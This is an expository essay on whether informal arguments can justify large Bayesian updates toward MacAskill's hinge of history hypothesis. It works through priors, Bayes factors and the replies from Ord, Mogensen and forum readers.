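# Can informal arguments about the long-run future justify large changes in belief?

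## The question and the Bayesian terms it uses

Some claims about the distant future would matter enormously if true but are almost impossible to check, such as the claim that people alive now can settle how the rest of civilisation's history goes. Nobody can observe the far future, so people who defend such claims mostly argue in ordinary language from premises that seem plausible. The question is how much these arguments should change anyone's mind, and in particular whether they can justify giving real weight to a claim that one began by thinking almost certainly false. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the philosopher MacAskill (2019) argued that the arguments available at the time were too weak for that.

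A good deal of money and many careers depend on the answer. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects its commitments to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it described its decision to concentrate on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Wiblin says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that over a million people visit the 80,000 Hours site each year and thousands have changed their careers.

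Some of the reasoning behind these decisions relies on observations rather than informal argument. Coefficient Giving points to AI companies' revenue growth and rapid progress in AI capabilities, which bear on how soon powerful AI will arrive. It also thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if that took a long time. But revenue growth does little to support the further claim that powerful AI will lock something in for the very long run. 80,000 Hours makes a mild version of this claim when it writes of a window for influence "before laws and norms are set in place".

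MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that money left alone for 200 years at a real return of 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold. A donor who cares equally about people regardless of when they live therefore has a strong reason to invest and let someone else spend the money later. The main reason to spend now instead would be that today's opportunities are far better than future ones.

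### The hinge of history

The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." MacAskill notes that Parfit asserted this in passing in his books, without discussing arguments for or against it. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, Parfit said it now seemed fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. If so, only we can give rise to a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, and we could destroy ourselves first.

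To assess the claim, we have to define "important". MacAskill proposes comparing times by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. He calls this the influentialness of the time. It depends partly on knowledge, so a time can fail to be the hinge either because little is at stake or because the people living in it don't understand what is at stake. For example, if a hunter-gatherer had a chance to shape the whole human future but no way of finding out about it, that moment would be pivotal but not influential in MacAskill's sense, because nobody living then could have turned resources into expected good.

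In his 2019 essay, MacAskill defined the hinge of history hypothesis as the claim that we are living at the most influential time ever, usually taking a century as the unit of time. In the later paper, he restates it as the claim that we are among the very most influential people who will ever live, out of a truly astronomical number. This is bolder than anything Parfit wrote, because it is about people alive today rather than the next few centuries. MacAskill chose the bolder version deliberately, because a donor should still save if the decisive time is two hundred years away.

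MacAskill describes two pictures of history that would make the hypothesis true, or something close to it.

The Time of Perils view takes its name from a passage in Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in which planetary civilisations invent the means of destroying themselves and some survive the dangerous period while others perish. On this view, humanity entered that period when it developed nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens will make it worse. It also holds that the risk of extinction will fall to a low level within a few centuries, because either our wisdom will have caught up with our technology or we will have spread to other planets. The view requires this fall as well as high risk today, since if the risk stays high forever, we shouldn't expect a long future to protect. If the risk is even higher in some later century, that century may be more important than ours. And if nobody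 can do anything about the risk, the view has no bearing on what we should do.

According to the Value Lock-In view, a coming technology will let whoever controls it keep their values in force indefinitely. The best-known version concerns artificial intelligence, and MacAskill associates it with Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roughly, someone builds an AI system that can improve its own intelligence, each improvement makes the next one easier, and the system soon surpasses the rest of humanity combined. The system's goals then determine what happens to the resources of the accessible universe, unless people have aligned it with human values, in which case their preferences do. MacAskill's 2019 essay also gives a more general form, in which the decisive step is any technique for engineering the next generation's values, including genetic engineering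 or advanced brainwashing.

In 2019, MacAskill had the impression that many of the longtermists he knew, people who judge actions mainly by their effects on the very long run, would have put the probability of the hypothesis above 30%. Whether an argument could justify a probability that high depends on the probability one starts with and on how strongly the argument supports the hypothesis.

### Credence, odds and the Bayes factor

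A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A person's credence before taking in a piece of evidence is the prior, and their credence afterwards is the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the two norms that most philosophers in this tradition accept: credences should obey the laws of probability, and a person who learns something should drop every possibility it rules out and scale up their credences in the rest proportionally. These norms do not settle what the prior should be. Some Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the laws of probability, while others require, roughly, that people spread their credence evenly unless they have a reason not to.

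The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 5 makes odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

Bayes factor = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, works through an example of a medical test. One patient in five has a disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the Bayes factor of a positive result is 90 ÷ 30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 who are sick and 24 of the 80 who are healthy test positive, so 18 of the 42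 patients who test positive, or about 43%, are sick.

How informative a test is depends on both how often it detects the disease in sick people and how rarely it comes back positive for healthy people. People often expect a higher figure here because the test catches 90% of cases, which is only the first of these factors. If a test came back positive for everybody, it would catch every case, but a doctor would learn nothing from the result.

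Bayes factors multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains. A second positive result from an unrelated test of the same quality would bring the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. Rerunning the same blood sample through the same faulty machine would add very little evidence.

Now suppose the disease is rare and only one person in 100,000 has it. The same positive result, with the same factor of 3, leaves the patient with a probability of about 3 in 100,000. MacAskill suggested 1 in 100,000 in 2019, as a very rough prior for the claim that this century is the most influential of all, and he counted anything above 1 in 10 as significant credence. To get from one to the other, the odds have to go from 1 to 99,999 up to 1 to 9. The Bayes factor needed is 99,999 ÷ 9, or about 11,100. (He gives 10,000, which is the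 ratio of the two probabilities and close enough for his purpose.) Starting from the same prior, evidence of different strengths leads to these credences:

| Bayes factor of the evidence | Credence afterwards, from a prior of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 1 in 33,000 |
| 100 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 11,111 | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 2 |

A factor that large would require nine independent positive results from the medical test. Statisticians who use Harold Jeffreys's scale call a factor of 100 "decisive", but here it would still leave the odds at about a thousand to one against the claim.

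A footnote in MacAskill's later paper defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence divided by the probability of its negation given the evidence, but that is the formula for the posterior odds. His calculations in the main text use the Bayes factor in its ordinary sense, so the slip doesn't affect them.

### What makes an argument informal

An informal argument is a chain of reasoning in ordinary language whose premises people judge plausible but have not measured, modelled or proved. Parfit gave a short example in his 2015 talk. He argued that several things could end human history soon, the simplest being a large asteroid, and that settling other parts of space would guard against many of them. He concluded that this is the most dangerous period, because the danger will be less critical once we have spread out. Each step sounds reasonable, but it is hard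 to say how confident anyone should be in the conclusion.

A measurement is different because the hypothesis implies what the instruments should show. Einstein's general relativity implies that the Sun deflects starlight. In 1919 Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the deflection during an eclipse, and the result surprised physicists. The probability of the observation was near 1 if the theory was true and, in the judgment of most physicists at the time, a good deal lower if it was false. We can therefore estimate both probabilities in the Bayes factor, at least roughly.

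Someone who extrapolates a trend has a series of past values and can check how accurate earlier extrapolations were. But those values alone don't show when the trend will change. The world economy grows at around 3.5% a year, and MacAskill calculates that even 2% annual growth for 10,000 years would yield 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth will therefore have to slow at some point, but the trend can't be used to predict when.

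An argument about the remote future can rest on calculations from known physics, so distance in time does not make an argument informal. For example, astronomers can use what they know of how stars like the Sun age to defend the claim that the Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion years.

Nor is faulty logic. In a proof the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion, and an informal argument can have that property too. One could set out Parfit's reasoning as a valid deduction without much trouble. All the doubt would then sit in the premises. A mathematician's premises are axioms or earlier theorems, whereas Parfit needs it to be true that spreading through space removes most of the danger, and that is a judgement. (MacAskill disputes it: a hostile superintelligence would not find two planetary systems much harder to deal with than one.)

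The boundary is not sharp, because informal arguments usually include some data. For example, astronomers have good estimates of how often large asteroids strike the Earth, and MacAskill puts the annual risk at about one in a hundred million. Such an argument is still informal because its conclusion depends mostly on steps that have no comparable data to support them.

Bayes' rule still applies to such an argument. A person who reads *Superintelligence* learns that somebody has produced an argument this persuasive and that it has survived whatever scrutiny it has had, but they don't observe anything about the far future. The Bayes factor is the probability of such an argument turning up if the conclusion is true, divided by the probability of it turning up if the conclusion is false. Suppose the first probability is 1, which is generous. A factor of 11,111 then requires the second to be less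 than one in 11,000. This second probability is the false-positive rate of arguments, and it corresponds to the 30% of healthy patients who test positive.

### Three questions that people run together

A medical test has definite error rates, so a positive result has a definite Bayes factor, whether or not anyone has looked it up. The strength of an informal argument, in the same sense, depends on how often arguments like it turn up for true claims and for false ones.

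The owner of the unlabelled box could estimate that strength by testing a few hundred people whose condition is already known and working out the error rates. There is no obvious way to do this for arguments about the fate of civilisation. According to the *Inductive Logic* entry, the method's basic rule is useful only where one can determine the ratio of likelihoods or put reasonable bounds on it. Navarro (2023), in *A personal essay on Bayes factors*, similarly reports that, in statistical practice, Bayes factors have been helpful only when the prior was trustworthy and the models were well understood.

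When the strength of the evidence cannot be known, it can still be reasonable to act on a hypothesis without believing it is likely. A doctor with the unlabelled box and a very ill patient may start treatment if it is cheap and the disease is deadly, but would be wrong to tell the patient that the diagnosis is likely. Similarly, MacAskill's essay suggests it is plausible that credences of 30% and 0.1% in the hinge of history hypothesis would both call for significant spending on whatever would be best if the hypothesis were true, though the difference could change how much to spend now and how much to save.

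People arguing about the long-run future easily confuse these questions. An argument may be strong evidence even if nobody can say how strong it is. High stakes can be a good reason to act on a possibility, but they don't make it more probable.

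## Theory: MacAskill's case that informal arguments are too weak

MacAskill argues that the hinge of history hypothesis starts out so improbable that only extraordinary evidence could make it likely, and that the informal arguments for it are far too weak. He first made the case in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Readers who disagreed wrote long replies. He published a revised version in 2022 as a chapter in *Ethics and Existence*, a volume on Parfit's legacy. The chapter has the same conclusion but uses different numbers and leaves out some of the post's most informative calculations.

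### Where the low prior comes from

In the 2019 post, MacAskill gives civilisation a 0.01% chance of surviving for a trillion years, until roughly when the last stars will form. A trillion years is ten billion centuries, and 0.01% of that is a million, so the expected number of future centuries is at least a million. If each is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a 1 in a million chance. But later centuries have fewer people after them to affect, so he considers only the first tenth of civilisation's history, which raises the prior to 1 in 100,000.

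He called this very rough, and a reader, William Kiely, found a mistake in it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that civilisation ends this century and a 90% chance that it lasts 1,000 centuries. The average is about 900 centuries, so MacAskill's method gives our century about a 1 in 900 chance of being the most influential one remaining. But if civilisation ends this century, ours is the only one remaining and so the most influential, which means the chance must be at least 10%. The correct method is to calculate the chance for each possible length and then average those chances, which gives 10.09%.

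MacAskill agreed that he had "messed up this bit", but he kept the low prior by changing the claim. Someone who cares about the very long run mainly wants to know about worlds with an enormous future, so he now assumes such a future and asks how likely we are to be at its hinge. In a March 2020 edit, he put the prior at 1/n for a civilisation that lasts n centuries. That gives a prior of 1 in 100,000 for a civilisation lasting ten million years and 1 in ten billion for one lasting a trillion years.

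The formula follows from what Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption. MacAskill uses a wording by the philosopher Teru Thomas: "A rational agent's priors locate him uniformly at random within each possible world." Before considering any evidence about yourself, you should reason as if you were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. For example, MacAskill says your prior for being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland should be 100 in 5.4 million. Philosophers disagree about whether your priors should also favour worlds with more people, but MacAskill doesn't need to settle that, because he fixes the size of the population before asking where we are in it.

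The chapter counts people instead of centuries. The philosopher Toby Ord had urged something like this under the post, pointing out that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. (Ord also rejected the uniform prior itself and proposed one thousands of times higher.) MacAskill's question becomes how likely we are to be among the million most influential people ever, and he gives three sizes for the future population:

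| People still to come | Basis | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | a deliberately low figure | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
| 10,000 trillion | a billion people a century while the Earth stays habitable | 1 in 10 billion | about 1.1 billion |
| a trillion trillion | the same population around 0.1% of the Milky Way's stars | 1 in a million trillion | about 10^17 |

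MacAskill uses the lowest population for his main calculation and rounds the factor to 10 million. This is the most favourable of the three cases for the hypothesis, but the evidence still has to be about a thousand times stronger than the post required. The requirement rose because he had changed the claim and the way he counted, not because the arguments for the hypothesis had become weaker.

Mogensen (2023), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that the definition of influence behind this claim has important ambiguities that MacAskill doesn't resolve. Mogensen also criticises the argument from low priors.

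### The comparison with a clinical trial

To show how much evidence this is, MacAskill compares the arguments with a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign who gets a treatment. A trial's p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment has no effect. In his post, MacAskill says that a trial with a p-value of 0.05 has a Bayes factor of around 3, under reasonable assumptions.

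This is lower than most people would guess. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, separate what a trial promises beforehand from what its result is worth. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Before anyone sees the data, a significant result is 80 ÷ 5, or 16, times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. But "significant" covers everything from overwhelming results to ones that barely qualify, and a p-value of exactly 0.05 barely qualifies. For a known p-value below about 0.37, Bayarri and colleagues give an upper bound:

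Bayes factor ≤ 1 ÷ (−e × p × ln p)

At p = 0.05 the bound is about 2.5. Other reasonable assumptions allow slightly more than 3, so MacAskill's figure is fair.

As with the medical test, getting from the post's prior to 1 in 10 would take nine independent favourable results, and getting there from the chapter's prior would take fifteen. MacAskill finds it hard to see why the arguments for the Time of Perils or Value Lock-In views should count for much more than one such trial, let alone 3,000 times as much (the post's figure) or 3 million times as much (the chapter's).

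MacAskill gives two reasons, in nearly the same words in 2019 and 2022. The arguments generally lack data, trend extrapolation and a well-understood mechanism, and they have had little deep criticism, particularly from outside the community that produced them. Both weaknesses can raise the false-positive rate. It is much easier to build a plausible chain of reasoning for a false conclusion than to find measurements that support it, because measurements can contradict a hypothesis. Critics with no attachment to the conclusion may also find flaws that sympathetic readers miss.

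MacAskill says the arguments lack these supports "in general", which leaves room for exceptions. One reader replied to the post with an argument from trends. Over human history, economic output has grown by seven or eight orders of magnitude, and the growth rate has risen by three or four orders of magnitude. If growth sped up tenfold once more, a single century could see more growth than all of history so far. This is real trend extrapolation, but it supports a conclusion about output, and a conclusion about influence requires a further judgement.

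The comparison with a trial helps show how much is being demanded of the arguments, but it can't tell us how strong they are. Even within science, a factor of 3 is near the low end of the range, since it comes from a single study whose result only just reached the usual threshold. On the same bound, a p-value of about 3 in a million could correspond to a factor of 10,000, and particle physicists normally want an even smaller p-value before they announce a discovery.

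The trial's factor also rests on a statistical model of what the data would look like if the treatment did nothing, but nobody has a comparable model of which arguments people would come up with if this century were unimportant. MacAskill never derives a factor of 3 for the informal arguments. He puts the burden on the other side to explain why they deserve a larger one. He doesn't examine the arguments of *Superintelligence* or Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) in detail, which he says would take him too far afield.

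Evidence can be less rigorous than a trial without being weaker, as MacAskill's own example of a pack of cards shows.

### Fishiness

Strong enough evidence can overcome a tiny prior. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it face up, the chance of getting that exact order was about 1 in 10^68, far lower than any prior MacAskill gives for the hinge hypothesis. Yet looking at the cards is enough to convince you of their order, because you would almost certainly not see this order if they were in a different one. So a tiny prior can't be the whole objection to the hinge hypothesis, and MacAskill doesn't claim that it is.

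MacAskill adds that the hypothesis is "fishy". Suppose the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the two to the ace of diamonds, and so on. A shuffled pack is exactly as likely to produce this order as any other, but a better explanation is that nobody shuffled it. If you had thought there was even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the dealer had forgotten to shuffle a new pack, you should now be practically certain of it. A random-looking order gives you no such reason to doubt the shuffle, because an unshuffled new pack wouldn't produce it. MacAskill credits the distinction to the philosopher Paul Horwich, who wrote about surprising events.

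In the case of the hinge, the observation is that we seem to be living at the most influential time, and the better explanation is that we have reasoned badly. He states this as an inequality between two products:

P(reasoning badly) × P(seems like the hinge, if reasoning badly) ≫ P(reasoning well) × P(seems like the hinge, if reasoning well)

MacAskill puts no numbers in it, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose you reason well about such questions 90% of the time. When you do, you conclude that you are at the hinge only if you really are, which has a prior of 1 in 100,000. When you reason badly, you reach that conclusion 1% of the time. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, and the right side is 0.9 × 0.00001, or about 9 in a million. Mistaken conclusions that you are at the hinge outnumber correct ones by about 110 to 1, even though you usually reason well. MacAskill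 notes that concluding you lived in the 1,047th most influential century would be much less suspicious, since it would give you no such reason to doubt your assumptions.

The calculation and the Bayes factor both depend on how easily bad reasoning leads people to think they are at the hinge. The more easily it does, the higher the false-positive rate and the lower the Bayes factor. MacAskill presents fishiness and the weakness of the arguments as separate steps, but anyone who has already given the arguments a low Bayes factor because they could easily mislead shouldn't discount them again for being fishy.

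He has specific reasons to expect mistakes. Events around us are more salient than those of the remote past or future. People who want the world to do much more about extinction risk, among whom he includes himself, also have a motive to overstate it. In the post he adds that people have often overestimated the dangers of new technologies, such as the bicycle and the train, though he admits these examples are only anecdotes. The chapter repeats the claim of a poor track record without the examples. He also says in the post that he dislikes using biases to dismiss an argument outright, and thinks they should only make us cautious.

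Besides bad reasoning, MacAskill considers the possibility that we are in a simulation. He argues in the post that our descendants might run computer simulations of the most important periods of their past, so anyone who seems to be living at the hinge should suspect that they are in one. A reader tried priors of 0.1% for the hinge, 10% for a simulation and 1% for arguments that are convincing but wrong. If each of these would certainly make our time look like the hinge, the probabilities become about 90% for a simulation, 9% for convincing but wrong arguments and slightly less than 1% for the hinge. MacAskill was reluctant to accept the simulation explanation and preferred the more ordinary one that some of the arguments aren't very strong. The chapter leaves simulations out, which seems wise, because the reader's result depends almost entirely on his 10% prior for a simulation.

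### How often a century looks like the hinge

MacAskill also gives a more direct calculation in the post. He grants that if we were at the hinge, we would certainly have apparent evidence of it, so the numerator of the Bayes factor is 1. He guesses that in a century that isn't the hinge, people would have equally strong-seeming evidence about 1% of the time. The factor is therefore 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to a posterior of about 1 in 1,000.

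The 1% would be right if one of the past hundred centuries had given people seemingly good reasons to think they were living at the hinge. MacAskill considers this conservative, citing the beginnings of Christianity and Islam, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars, among other candidates. If ten of the hundred centuries qualified, the factor would fall to 10 and the posterior to about 1 in 10,000.

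A reader objected that people have also made the opposite mistake. Lucretius and Newton both argued that the rapid progress of their own times was not unusual. MacAskill replied that this doesn't help the hypothesis, because if people at a real hinge could fail to notice it, the numerator is less than 1, which lowers the factor further.

This is a better argument than the comparison with a trial, because it includes an estimate of the false-positive rate, which is the quantity that matters, and the basis for that estimate. It also gives informal arguments much more weight, since a factor of 100 is over thirty times what he allows for the trial, but the hypothesis remains very improbable.

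The guess of 1% is open to question, however, because it lumps together very different grounds for thinking one's own time decisive. A detailed argument about a particular technology might produce false alarms less often than the founding of a religion does, but the historical record is too short to show this. Even if none of the past hundred centuries had produced a false alarm, the true rate could easily be as high as 3%, so history could never establish the rate of less than 1 in 11,000 that the hypothesis requires.

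Some of these alarms may also have been only partly false. The same post lists the period when the major world religions took shape, the colonial period and the Second World War as candidates for unusually influential times. Someone who lived in one of those periods and thought it exceptionally important may have been right about that, and wrong only in thinking that no other time would matter more.

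Updating the chapter's prior of 1 in 100 million by a factor of 100 would give a posterior of about 1 in a million, though the chapter doesn't include this calculation.

### The credence MacAskill reached himself

In a footnote to the post, MacAskill puts his own credence higher, at 0.1% to 1%, and says that it "feels very made-up and very unstable". Getting there from his prior of 1 in 100,000 requires a Bayes factor of roughly 100 to 1,000.

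He attributes this increase to broad considerations about our place in history. We live early, and earlier generations can influence the values of later ones. Economic growth is unusually fast. Everyone lives on one planet, which makes it easier to cooperate and easier to go extinct. Some of these are well-established facts, but concluding from any of them that we are unusually influential requires an informal judgement. So MacAskill allows reasoning that is at least partly informal to count for between 30 and 300 times as much as his trial.

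*Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a commentary on the chapter, calls it unfortunate that MacAskill no longer gives his own prior and posterior. But MacAskill concedes more in the chapter than he did in the footnote. He thinks the chapter's strongest argument for the hypothesis is that growth can't stay this fast for long. He says that anyone who thinks it even 10% likely that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should have at least 10% credence that our time is among the most influential 10,000 years.

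According to the chapter, the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, or 100,000 periods of 10,000 years. If each period starts out equally likely, the argument from growth raises the credence from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, which requires a Bayes factor of about 11,100. MacAskill found it hard to believe that an informal argument could have a Bayes factor of that size. He may not accept the full 10%, but he concludes that the most influential people "may well live within the next few thousand years".

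A credence of 10% spread evenly over 10,000 years gives each century 0.1%, which is the bottom of the range in his footnote. A higher credence for our century requires evidence that distinguishes it from the centuries just after it. MacAskill says, correctly, that the argument from growth doesn't provide this. An argument that a decisive technology will arrive within a few decades would, so his complaints about missing supports and missing critics matter most for arguments of that kind.

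The evidence for this last step doesn't have to be extraordinary, though. Gregory Lewis, another reader of the post, had pointed out that donors only need to compare the present with times to which they could actually pass on their money. MacAskill accepts this in the chapter and considers a restricted claim about the next 1,000 years. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* gives an example in which the best time to spend is some 20-year period within those 1,000 years, so the prior that we are in it is 1 in 50. A Bayes factor of between 5 and 6 would raise that to 1 in 10, and two trials like MacAskill's would be more than enough, as long as they were evidence about these 20 years in particular. Fast growth and life on a single planet are not, because both may well be just as true of people in 2100.

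## Theory: how much the choice of prior decides

Toby Ord accepted that informal arguments probably couldn't overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's, but he rejected that prior. In the discussion under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he wrote that MacAskill's argument depends mostly on it, and he proposed an alternative prior under which quite ordinary evidence would be enough. This surprised MacAskill, who had assumed that he and his critics disagreed mainly about how much weight to give the arguments for the Time of Perils and Value Lock-In views.

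### Ord's prior

MacAskill had spread his credence evenly over a fixed stretch of the future. Ord thinks this is usually a mistake when a quantity has no natural upper limit, because the end point is arbitrary. He would let the probability fall as one looks further ahead. He also argues that it should fall in this case because extinction or a permanent lock-in of values can happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. Suppose such an event has a known 1% chance of happening in any century, provided it hasn't happened already. The chance that it happens in the first century is 1%, but the chance that it happens in the hundred-and-first is only 0.37%.

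Nobody knows the true rate, so Ord uses Laplace's rule of succession, which deals with unknown rates. Call the chance per century p, and suppose that before any history every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each century that passes without the event makes the high values less credible. After n such centuries, the chance for the next one is the average of p, weighted by how credible each value still is:

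∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so if none of them contained the event, the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers to start from the Jeffreys prior, which favours values of p close to 0 or 1 over those in between. The formula is then 1 ÷ (2n + 2), which gives 1 in 4,002.

His next step makes a bigger difference. He thinks we should measure history with a clock that ticks once for each life. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century counts for about a twentieth of history so far instead of a two-thousandth. The chance becomes about 1 in 20 on Laplace's rule and 1 in 40 on the Jeffreys prior. (Dividing history into 20 blocks gives 1 in 22 and 1 in 42, but Ord ignores the extra 2, which depends only on how finely one cuts up the time.)

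| Prior | Chance for this century | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from MacAskill's post | 1 in 100,000 | about 11,100 |
| Jeffreys, counting centuries | 1 in 4,002 | about 440 |
| Laplace, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | about 220 |
| Jeffreys, counting lives | 1 in 40 | about 4 |
| Laplace, counting lives | 1 in 20 | about 2 |

Two people can agree exactly on how strong the arguments are and still reach opposite conclusions because they started with different priors. A Bayes factor of 3, as in the clinical trial MacAskill used for comparison, would raise a prior of 1 in 20 to about 14%. The factor of 100 from his calculation about false alarms would raise the same prior to 84%, but it raised MacAskill's much lower prior to only 1 in 1,000.

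### An event or a superlative

MacAskill replied that Ord's formula gives the chance that a decisive event happens this century, whereas his own question was about the chance that we are the most influential people ever. He illustrated the difference with a world in which only three people will ever live. Under Laplace's rule, applied to each in turn, the first has a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, the second 1/2 × 1/3, and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1, because one of the three has to be the most influential. A total of 3/4 would be fine for an event, because the other 1/4 is the chance that it happens in none of the three lifetimes. Under the same rule, the first person would also have to be 50% confident of being the strongest person who will ever live, even if she knew that billions of people would follow.

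Ord agreed that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, or for other superlatives in a population of known size. But he thought the two questions were connected, because a century in which humanity dies out or locks in its values has a good chance of being the most influential one. Anyone who thinks such an event fairly likely this century therefore can't give a tiny probability to this century being the most influential. He in turn found it "fishy" that MacAskill's approach leaves almost no chance of extinction or lock-in during the next century. MacAskill's original figures gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting ten billion centuries. If every century were equally dangerous, that would imply an extinction risk of about one in a billion per century.

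MacAskill's objection about the start date is more serious. Laplace's rule gives 1 in 102 if we count from the beginning of civilisation, about 100 centuries ago, but about 1 in 50,000 if we count from when our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, perhaps 50,000 centuries ago. Ord answered that the start date matters much less if we count lives, because early populations were so small. That is true, but it makes his prior depend even more on the decision to count lives.

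MacAskill also pointed out that one could apply Laplace's rule separately to a lock-in of Kantian values, of fascist values, of utilitarian values and so on. Each would get the same probability as a lock-in of any kind, which is inconsistent. Ord suggested first judging how long it would take for each event to have an even chance of happening, then using the rule only to lower the probability as time passes without the event. This is a sensible repair, but the answer now depends on the initial judgement, and people who disagree about the hinge will disagree about that too.

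The most awkward problem came from a reader who asked how probable it was, on Ord's prior, that the decisive event had already happened. Ord admitted that it was very probable. On Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event is only 1 in 2,001. (He had at first described the prior as giving each order of magnitude of time the same chance of containing the event. In fact each gets about a tenth of the chance of the one before.)

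This weakens what looked like Ord's safest argument. He argued that someone unsure which prior to use should mix them, and that giving his even a modest share would keep the hinge fairly probable. Suppose you give half your credence to Laplace's rule and half to a view on which decisive events almost never happen. If you average the chances the two priors give today, the chance for this century is about 1 in 4,000. But if you mix the priors at the start of human history and then update, 2,000 quiet centuries reduce the share of Laplace's rule from a half to 1 in 2,002, and the chance for this century falls to about 1 in 4 million. Ord conceded that this second way of mixing may be better, and that it would reduce or eliminate the effect.

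### Influence over a long future

Another reader objected that Ord's 5% comes mostly from short futures. If humanity dies out this century, of course we are among the most influential people who remain. But MacAskill's claim was about a vast future, and high influence over a vast future is improbable on Ord's prior too.

Ord had noted that his prior matches one proposed by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, on which there is an x% chance that we are among the first x% of all people who will ever live. About 100 billion people have lived. On Gott's prior, the chance that the total will reach 100 trillion is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it will reach 10,000 trillion is 1 in 100,000. The chance that we are at the hinge of a future of either size can't be higher than the chance of that future. Raising it to 10% would take a Bayes factor of at least 111 in the first case and 11,100 in the second,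 which is what MacAskill's original prior required.

Ord answered with an argument about expected value. On Gott's prior, a future ten times as large is a tenth as likely, so every order of magnitude adds the same amount to the expected number of future people, and the total is infinite. He admitted that this may be "quite brittle", since any firm upper limit on the population makes the total finite. If the argument holds, it is a reason to work on extinction risk in case the future is vast. But it doesn't make it likely that we are at the start of such a future, so the objection still applies to what we should believe.

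In a reply in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, Mogensen thinks the claim that we live at the hinge shouldn't assume a vast future. Parfit meant that humanity's survival is especially uncertain now. Mogensen points out that on MacAskill's definition, learning that we live at the hinge would remove all urgency from preventing extinction this century, because the definition implies that humanity survives for a very long time. He suggests requiring only that the *expected* future population be astronomical. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, then the prior for being among the million most influential of them is the average of 1/N over all the possible futures. Kiely found that the original post had mistakenly used 1 divided by the average of N.

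The two can differ enormously. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people in the current generation are the last, the average of 1/N is at least 0.1 ÷ 7,700, or 1 in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude above the lowest prior in MacAskill's chapter. Raising it to 10% would still take a Bayes factor of about 8,600. Much of that remaining gap comes from setting the size of the most influential group at one million, which MacAskill chose only as an illustration. If the group could include everyone now alive, the same 10% chance of extinction would put the prior at 10% or more.

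MacAskill had given a reason for including the vast future in his hypothesis. People who hold the Time of Perils or Value Lock-In view usually think we have a fair chance of getting through, so they should also think it fairly likely both that we are at the hinge and that an enormous future follows. Ord, for example, puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six. So MacAskill's hypothesis may not be exactly what Parfit meant, but the people he criticises should believe it if they are right.

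### Being early

If the future is vast, we are living extremely early in it, which is surprising whether or not we are influential. Suppose 100 trillion people will ever live. A person picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among the first 100 billion. About a twentieth of those 100 billion are alive now, so being alive at the hinge would be only about 20 times as surprising as being this early.

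Another critic on the forum argued from this that MacAskill was doubting the wrong claim. Early people quite plausibly have unusual influence, since they are few and still live on one planet, while their descendants may spread so far apart that no single disaster or decision can affect them all. On this view, a low prior should instead make us doubt that we are early people with a vast future ahead. The same critic noted that the prior counts equally against MacAskill's advice to save. If money can grow for centuries, someone living near the beginning has a far better chance to do good by investing than almost anyone later, and being in that position is just as improbable as being at the hinge. MacAskill's definition of influence leaves out investment, so this objection affects his practical advice but not the hypothesis itself.

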